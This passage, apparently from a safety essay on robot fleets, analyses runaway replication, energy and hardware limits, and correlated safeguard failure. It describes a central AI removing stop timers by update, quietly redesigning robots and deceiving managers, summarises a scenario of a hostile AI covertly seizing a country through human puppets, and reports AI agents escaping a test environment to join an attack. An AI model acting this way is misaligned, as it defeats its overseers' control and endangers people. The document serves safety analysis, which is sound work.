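Freitas's recommendations included an immediate international moratorium on building self-copying robots that forage for themselves, satellite monitoring of the Earth's surface for unexplained hot spots, and research on defences. He concluded that if the robots took 20 months to spread, there would be plenty of time to respond.

In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message to an online discussion group, Finney (2000) called the assumption behind the 20-month figure "absurd" because it requires the robots to consume the living world while trying to avoid notice. People would see the destruction long before the warming was measurable. This objection makes the figure less relevant as a forecast, but it also suggests that detection would be even easier than Freitas claimed.

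Finney's objection about efficiency is stronger. Freitas notes that plants use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix, so the 100-megajoule figure assumes that advanced machines would be less efficient than plants. At 10 megajoules, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. Finney overstated his case when he added that the most efficient designs could finish in minutes. The 76-second figure he cited leaves out waste heat and assumes that a robot can copy itself in one second, a speed Freitas considered probably unachievable.

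Finney and McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, both objected that detecting the robots does not by itself stop them. McCluskey cited AIDS, wildfires and military invasions, which can do great damage even when people detect them early. Freitas had described defences, including 10^21 tiny robots that would inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year. Finney replied that this would take some of the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable, while the attacking robots in Freitas's paper were less efficient than plants.

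McCluskey also questioned whether the robots would have to convert what they destroyed. A replicator might turn 10% of the nearby living matter into copies and cut up or store the rest. It would then spread about ten times as fast for the same amount of heat. He argued that the calculation should start from the least energy needed to kill living things, whereas Freitas had calculated only the energy needed to rebuild them as robots.

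### Robots that feed themselves

Large robots that eat already exist, although they are slow. *Artificial symbiosis*, by Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues, describes EcoBot II, a 780-gram robot that ran on flies. Its power came from microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria from sewage sludge digest food and release electrons. The electrons flow through the robot's circuits and then combine with hydrogen ions and oxygen from the air to form water.

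The researchers put one fly in each of EcoBot II's fuel cells. The robot stored energy for about 14 minutes, moved for two or three seconds, then repeated the cycle. It took six hours to travel 50 centimetres. In longer tests, it ran for an average of 11 days on one fly per cell and travelled two metres, a distance a skimmer covers in about seven seconds. EcoBot II could digest the flies, but people had to catch them, load them and moisten the electrodes.

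Its successor, described in *EcoBot-III* (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, 2010), came closer to feeding itself. It was designed to collect food and water, digest the food and get rid of the waste. It ran on sludge for seven days before a mechanical failure required human help. Popular Science's *Self-Sustaining Robot Equipped with New Artificial Gut Eats, and Excretes* (2010) reported that the robot used only 1% of the chemical energy in its food.

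Fuel cells that converted even 1% of the energy in algae to electricity could defeat the energy limit on the reservoir, where the skimmers collect algae all day. A kilogram of dried algae might contain about 17 megajoules, which is Freitas's figure for vegetable protein. One per cent of that is 47 watt-hours, almost a full charge. The fuel cells would probably deliver it very slowly, but a skimmer that could wait to recharge would never run out of energy. The owners could prevent this by leaving out the fuel cells, just as they leave out the tools for building.

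Burning plants releases their energy faster than digesting them. The Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot, or EATR, was a project for DARPA, the US military's research agency, to build a vehicle that would gather plants and burn them in an engine. The design included an arm that could operate a circular saw. According to Biodiesel Magazine, the developer expected a kilowatt-hour of electricity from every 1.4 to 5.4 kilograms of dry vegetation, enough to drive 3 to 13 kilometres. If the vegetation contained as much energy as wood, about 4% to 14% of that energy would become electricity.

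These figures were projections. The companies announced in July 2009 that they had finished the first phase, and planned to have a prototype by April 2011. The announcement led to rumours that the vehicle would eat people. Scientific American's *Biomass-Fueled Robot to Chow Down On Veggies, Not People, Makers Insist* reports the companies' reply that it would eat only plants. A working EATR could have refuelled itself almost anywhere plants grow, so its owners could not have stopped it by withholding fuel.

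### Sunlight and wall sockets

Solar panels are a simpler way to power a robot. Suppose a skimmer had a 0.06-square-metre panel on its lid that was 20% efficient. On a day with 4 kilowatt-hours of sunlight per square metre, it would collect 48 watt-hours, again almost a full charge. The owners couldn't turn off this energy source, so the skimmer could work for about five hours a day until something broke.

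NASA's solar-powered rover Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004 for a mission planned to last about 90 days. It worked for more than 14 years, until a dust storm blocked the sunlight in June 2018. If its panels collected an average of only 400 watt-hours a day, they gathered about 2,100 kilowatt-hours in that time, more than four times what the batteries of all 10,000 skimmers can hold.

Designers could make a solar robot stop charging unless its owners regularly gave it permission, but a fault or an intruder could disable that rule. Leaving out the solar panel avoids this risk because the robot then has no way to charge from sunlight.

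Indoors, a robot may find a source of energy in every room. In the 1960s, engineers at Johns Hopkins University built a machine called the Beast, which wandered the corridors, found wall sockets and plugged itself in to recharge. It had a few dozen transistors and no computer. Finding and using a socket therefore doesn't require much intelligence, and a designer can't assume that a simple robot is unable to do it.

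A special plug would stop a skimmer from using ordinary sockets, although a person or another robot could fit an adapter. The owner of the socket might not notice, because a 50-watt-hour charge costs one cent at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour. Freitas proposed using satellites to look for unusual heat. They might detect billions of replicators, but they would not detect one robot drawing 10 watts in a basement.

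### Harm that takes little energy

An energy limit works best against harm that a robot must use its own energy to cause, such as building copies or digging through a wall, but it works poorly when a small action releases energy stored elsewhere.

Suppose a robot opens a stiff valve at the bottom of the reservoir's dam by turning it ten full turns at a torque of 50 newton-metres. The work is 50 × 2π × 10, or about 3,100 joules, which is less than 2% of the 180,000 joules a skimmer's battery holds. If a cubic metre of water a second then escaped from a depth of 20 metres, it would release about 700 million joules in the first hour, more than 200,000 times the energy the robot had used.

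A smaller battery wouldn't help much. To stop the robot from opening the valve, the owners would have to leave it with less energy than it needs for a few minutes of ordinary work. A locked valve or a robot without hands would be a better safeguard. A skimmer can't turn a valve, but several hundred of them could block the water intake by drifting against it, even with empty batteries.

Freitas argued that the same imbalance favors the defenders. He pointed out that destroying a complex machine usually takes fewer resources than building one, as when a small missile sinks a large ship. Defensive robots should therefore be able to stop replicators that are still multiplying. He acknowledged that the defenders lose much of this advantage once the replicators stop copying themselves and begin to destroy things, because both sides then have the easier task.

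### The cost in range and endurance

A skimmer that has to return to its dock can go at most 9 kilometres out, or 7.2 if it keeps a fifth of its charge in reserve. This range is enough for a small reservoir, but it would rule out most work at sea. Flying robots run out of charge much sooner. A small drone that needs 200 watts to hover would use up the same 50 watt-hours in 15 minutes.

Limiting the energy supply hinders rescue work most, because chargers connected to the mains may not work for days after a disaster such as an earthquake. A hundred ground robots that use 10 watts each would need 24 kilowatt-hours a day. A portable generator could supply this, but someone would have to bring it, refuel it and stay close enough for the robots to return. Beamed light wouldn't reach robots under the rubble, and a coil outside might be too far away to move them.

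A robot that could burn broken furniture or charge itself from sunlight would search for much longer, but its owners would have to rely on other safeguards to stop it. A larger battery would instead extend the search by a known number of hours and delay a forced shutdown by just as long. With 240 watt-hours, a 10-watt robot could search for a full day without help, but if it malfunctioned in the first minute, people might have to wait a full day for it to run down.

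## Does the safety argument hold?

A robot that malfunctions can do damage until its battery runs down, but the safety argument for a fleet like the skimmers is only about runaway spread, meaning unwanted growth in the number or reach of the machines. The argument has five premises:

1. The robots can't act for long without the central controller.
2. The robots can't copy themselves.
3. The robots can't gather their own energy.
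4. People control the central controller and the supplies of parts and energy.
5. These limits stay in place.

The conclusion of the safety argument is that runaway spread cannot occur. Phoenix and Treder made an early claim of this kind about manufacturing in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003). They proposed large, self-contained factories under central control instead of tiny machines that might get out of control, and wrote that such a factory "would pose no inherent danger".

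The first three premises are engineering claims. An engineer can test the first by switching off the pump-house computer and timing how long the skimmers take to stop, and the other two by looking inside a skimmer for building tools, solar panels and fuel cells. The last two premises are mostly about institutions, for example who has the keys to the switch room, who approves orders at the factory, and whether future owners will keep the current rules. Premise 4 is also partly an engineering claim, because people control a computer only if they have a working way to stop it.

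Premise 5 is hard to support because it has no end date. If there is a 1% chance each year that the owners drop one of the limits, the chance that they keep them all for 50 years is 0.99^50, or about 60%.

One working limit on instructions, parts or energy should be enough to stop the fleet from multiplying. The others are backups, and they help much less if the same event can defeat all of them.

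### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose the skimmers have three safeguards: a timer that stops the propellers when orders stop arriving, docks that people can switch off, and a factory that builds only what people order. If each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is one in a million. If there is also a 0.1% chance each year that the central AI defeats all three at once, the total chance rises to about 0.1%, a thousand times higher. Making the timer or the docks more reliable would hardly change that total.

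Whether the AI could do this depends on what the owners let it control.

| Safeguard | The AI only steers the skimmers | The AI also runs the docks, the factory and software updates |
|---|---|---|
| Stop timer | Works, because only people can change the program | The AI can send an update that removes it |
| Docks that people can switch off | Works | The AI can keep the docks on until someone cuts the mains |
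| Factory orders that people approve | Works | The AI can order more skimmers, or a different design |
| No building tools or solar panels on board | Works | Works for existing skimmers, but perhaps not for new ones |
| A mains breaker that people operate by hand | Works | Works |

Limits built into the hardware last only as long as the robots do. If a skimmer lasts five years, the factory replaces 2,000 of them a year. An AI that could change the design files could therefore give the whole fleet solar panels in five years without ordering any extra robots. The owners could catch this by opening up some of the new skimmers, as long as the inspectors didn't rely on records that the AI could alter.

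A sensible safeguard can also link two others that were separate. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, suggest several possible rules for mobile robots. One is that a robot should receive software updates only when it is at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. This would prevent an attacker from reprogramming it by radio, but an AI that controlled the charging stations could then both recharge and reprogram the robots. The owners could separate the two again by requiring every update to be signed with a key kept on a computer that the AI can't reach.

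Another of RAND's possible rules would stop a general-purpose AI from writing or downloading a robot's control program unless a person authorised and supervised it. This works only if the person checks the program. Someone who has to approve 200 updates in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each.

People can be a shared weakness too. If one manager approves the updates, the factory orders and the dock schedule, an AI or a criminal who deceives that manager defeats three safeguards. Giving the jobs to different people helps, unless they all rely on the same AI for information.

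### One AI with thousands of bodies

Making the robots weak doesn't make the AI that directs them weak. Central control lets a single AI act through 10,000 robots, and any improvement to the AI makes all of them more capable at once.

Vermeer and colleagues are most concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. They warn that an attacker may be "one software update or hack away" from using large numbers of ordinary robots to cause harm. One of their scenarios doesn't require machines to copy themselves. In it, robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads and railways.

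Their advice supports half of the skimmer design. They favour specialised robots with only the hardware and software they need for the job, because a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. They would also limit some robots' speed, strength and range of motion. They also say that a robot without enough on-board computing to run a large AI model is probably less useful to an attacker who has AGI. Limited on-board computing is less reassuring in a centrally controlled fleet, because the AI runs elsewhere and each robot needs only a radio to receive commands.

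The other half of the design, a general-purpose AI in charge, doesn't fit their advice well. One of their possible rules would ban AGI from the operating systems of mobile robots and use narrow AI built only for navigation and the task at hand. An AGI in the pump house would defeat the purpose of that rule, even though it wouldn't run on the robots themselves. The reservoir's owners could follow the rule by using an ordinary route planner, which is probably enough for skimming.

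In software, AIs have already exceeded their limits. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and about 700 of them joined an attack on another AI developer, Hugging Face.

The limits on the robots restrict what the AI can accomplish with them, but the objection is right that they don't restrict its reasoning, its access to networks or its dealings with people. If an AI with unwanted goals controlled only the skimmers, it could block the water intake or get in the way of boats, but it couldn't use them to repair its power supply or replace a failed chip, so it would still need people to keep it running.

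An undated forum post, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, explains why this dependence matters. A hostile AI that wanted to outlast humanity would first need robots, factories and power plants that worked without people. If it built them from conventional machines, people would see them and could attack before they were finished. Until then, the AI would depend on the electrical grid and a few data centres.

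The post also suggests a way around this obstacle. In its scenario, an AI secretly takes over one country through human puppets and builds the robots there, which might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. The country's people do whatever work the machines can't yet do. Keeping robots dependent on people is therefore a good safeguard only while the AI can't get enough people to help it.

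### Robots and factories that multiply together

The conclusion can be false even if premise 2 is true of every robot. Suppose it takes 1,000 robots to run a factory that makes 3,000 robots a year, and 2,000 robots need a year to build another such factory. Suppose also that people supply the materials and energy, and that nothing wears out.

| Start of year | Factories | Robots | Robots running factories | Robots building factories |
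|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 20 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 40 | 120,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |

After ten years, there would be 10,240 factories and almost 31 million robots. No robot can copy itself, and no factory can build another factory without robots, but together they double their numbers every year. If other robots also ran the mines and power plants, the system could keep growing without people.

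In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimated how fast a real economy could grow in this way. He used John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which an economy can expand by reinvesting its own output. He applied it to US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, assuming that AI and robots did all the work but production methods otherwise stayed the same.

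| Case | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Fully automated economy that reinvests everything | About 1 year |
| The same, allowing for the time that construction takes | Well under 2 years |
| Fully automated economy that reinvests half its output | 20 months |
| Fully automated economy without fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Electricity generation at the start of the changeover | About 4 years, then 2 |

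Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and extra factories would be useless without extra workers. If factories could also make the workers, the supply of workers would no longer limit growth. Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people.

These are estimates of what would be possible if AGI existed, and Binder says that current AI is not close to it. He also assumes that robots could replace people at a reasonable cost. His evidence is that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and that people have done skilled work with remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s. He thinks these machines lacked only a cheap and competent controller. If he is right, simple robots are less of a safeguard than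 they seem, because a clever enough AI could do a great deal with crude machines.

Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, researchers at Forethought, also call this kind of growth an "industrial explosion". Their paper *When will AI transform the physical world?* divides it into three phases: AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce without human labour, and finally factories build products atom by atom. They discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week, and the limits natural resources would set. The doubling time affects how long people would have to intervene. Growing from 1,000 robots to a billion takes 20 doublings, which would take 20 years at Binder's rate but less than five months at one doubling a week.

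The safety argument can still hold despite this objection if premise 2 covers more than the robots. The owners would have to show that all the machines the AI could control, including factories, mines and power plants, can't together make more of the same kinds without people. The skimmers currently meet this condition because people work in their factory and at its suppliers. How long other fleets will meet it depends on how much of such work machines can take over.

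### How many people the machines still need

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated when AI might become self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems would have enough factories, mines and robots to keep increasing their own numbers if every human died. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thought this more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

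Part of the disagreement is about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is probably their "brains", so better AI could quickly make existing bodies more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can move very precisely, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot may need repairs after a few days. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to 100 million or more robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

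Lee's example is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements. When he visited, the robots worked well and he expected them to be everywhere soon. Six years later, the company had grown a lot, but the robots were still not everywhere. He isn't sure why, but suspects a combination of reliability, repairs, human labour and low profits.

They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems to do this work because it is profitable, and that AI may get better at learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

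Cotra and Lee agree that there would probably be an earlier stage in which AI makes the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do the physical jobs that robots can't. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough to support millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take vastly more, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. For example, if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, someone has to be at that mine.

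The safety argument may depend more on how many people AI systems need than on when they become fully self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that today's systems depend on tens of millions of people. A hostile AI would have great difficulty coercing that many. She points out that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could be enough. Premise 4 could therefore weaken year by year without any single change that looked dangerous. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole chain of production and count how many people it still needs, which would give some warning.

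### Weapons that never copy themselves

After Drexler and Phoenix argued that manufacturers don't need self-replicating machines, Drexler wrote a newspaper article about the reaction, *You have been 'grey gooed'*. Drexler (2004) called the gray goo scenario of runaway replicators "an obsolete distraction", although he accepted that physical law doesn't rule it out. By then he thought the chief danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technologies while competing for money and power.

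A fleet of armed drones could satisfy all five premises and still kill many people. A factory that makes 1,000 drones a day makes 365,000 in a year. Each drone has a reproduction number of zero, and there are never more drones than the owners ordered.

This objection shows how little the argument covers, but doesn't refute it, because the argument is only about runaway spread. The limits that work well for skimmers also work less well for weapons. An exploding drone needs only one charge, so controlling charging limits its range but doesn't stop it from attacking. Central control even makes a large attack easier, because one person or program can order all the drones to take off.

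The undated blog post *If you are worried about dangerous AI* argues that remote-controlled weapons are as dangerous as autonomous ones if an AI can break into the computers that control them. It calls for a treaty banning both. If states won't agree, it proposes that people arm each weapon by hand and that the most destructive weapons be the hardest to operate remotely. If arming a drone takes one minute, ten soldiers need 100 minutes to arm a thousand of them. That delay would frustrate a commander, but it would also give people time to notice an order that should not have been sent.

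### Pressure to remove the limits

Premise 5 requires the owners to keep limits that may put them at a disadvantage. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. He argues that if one US state banned such robots, the factories would move to another, and that if the United States gave them up while China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to a ban, they would have to stop every other country from building or importing the robots, and he concludes that at least one would allow them.

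Slower growth can quickly leave a country behind. If two countries start with equal output, and one doubles its output every year while its more cautious rival doubles every two years, the first will produce eight times as much after six years.

Phoenix and Drexler argue that manufacturers have no economic reason to build runaway replicators, but this is only a partial reply. Even if competition gives manufacturers no reason to build robots that multiply in the wild, it may still give them a reason to replace the last human workers in robot factories.

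The pressure also depends on what each limit costs. If a worker paid $240 a day fits the final fuse in 500 robots a day, this adds 48 cents to the cost of each robot. A manufacturer could easily afford that until it wanted to produce more robots than its workers could finish. Leaving solar panels off indoor robots costs nothing. Owners will find it much harder to keep people in every stage of production, or to limit the range of a robot that has to work far from a dock.

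The pressure is strongest in war. A drone that stops when it loses its link is of little use against an enemy with a radio jammer, so armies have a reason to let drones continue without orders and choose targets themselves. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said in a joint statement that a race toward greater autonomy in weapons was already under way, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

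Laws and treaties could reduce this pressure by applying the same limits to all competitors. Vermeer and colleagues think such bans are possible but hard to enforce. The people affected first have to agree that a ban is worth its economic cost. Some builders may ignore it, and others may design robots that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose. There may also be too many machines for inspectors to check. But factories and mines are easier to find than computer programs, so inspectors would have a better chance of detecting a growing robot industry than a hidden copy of an AI.

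### Is the danger too remote?

If runaway replication is very unlikely, engineers might do better to spend their time on the risks from collisions, hacking and weapons. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was highly uncertain whether policy research on building products atom by atom would be effective while experts still disagreed about whether the technology was feasible. Freitas and Merkle describe an opposing argument, that research on molecular builders should be blocked altogether because the results could be so destructive.

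Whether the safety argument holds depends on which danger and which limit are being considered. Gray goo is still hypothetical, while companies are already trying to use robots in the factories that make robots. That alone is reason to pay more attention to the growth of robots and factories together.

A cheap limit can be worthwhile even against a very unlikely disaster. A limit that costs $10,000 a year pays for itself if it lowers the annual chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in a million. But nobody can measure probabilities that small for machines that don't exist, so this calculation can't show whether a limit with serious drawbacks is worthwhile. A skimmer doesn't need building tools, so it makes sense to leave them out. Fear of gray goo is a much weaker reason to give rescue robots small batteries, because people could die if the robots can't search for as long.

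### What the rules require

The main European law on robots as machines is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, it starts to apply on 20 January 2027. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that some provisions took effect earlier, and that machines placed on the EU market before 20 January 2027 must comply with a 2006 directive.

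Several of the new machinery regulation's requirements resemble the limits on the skimmers. According to *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary by CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers, an autonomous machine must send information and alerts to a supervisor, who must be able to stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. The machine must also stay within a defined working area, even when it goes to charge its batteries. If its behaviour can change through learning, the manufacturer's risk assessment must consider how the machine will behave after it goes on sale.

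The EU's Machinery Regulation also covers software changes that make a machine dangerous after it is sold. It defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require certain new protective measures. An update that removed a fail-safe state might qualify. Under a July 2026 amendment, the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will also move from the EU's AI Act to this Regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

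The Regulation's scope and definitions contain no category for machines that copy themselves. A robot built by another robot would probably count as an ordinary machine, and its manufacturer would be the person or company that produced it for sale or for their own use. The Regulation excludes weapons, machinery designed for the military or police, and research machinery for temporary use in laboratories. The laboratory exclusion would probably cover most experiments on self-replication. The Regulation also excludes means of transport on water, but not machinery mounted on them, so lawyers could disagree about how much of a skimmer it covers.

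International safety standards have a similar focus. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, deals with injuries to people who work near them and requires ways to stop a robot in an emergency. It addresses the hazards of each robot or installation but doesn't cover how many robots a factory might build.

Rules on autonomous weapons are less settled. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines them as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. The definition doesn't depend on where the computer is, so a swarm of simple drones would qualify if a central AI chose its targets, but not if human operators did. In 2023, a revised US Department of Defense directive required such weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

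In November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord on autonomous weapons, but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. All 128 parties to the underlying convention must agree before it can adopt an accord. Government experts will recommend whether the accord should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC wants the accord to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

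Calls to stop AI from replicating are mostly about software. In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. An AI that copied its program to another computer would break this rule, but a central AI that stayed on one computer might not, even if it doubled its swarm by ordering a factory to build 10,000 more robots.

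The voluntary Foresight Guidelines address physical self-replication, but mainly in molecular machines. A company could comply with them and still run a factory where robots build robots, as long as no single machine contained both the equipment and the instructions for copying itself.
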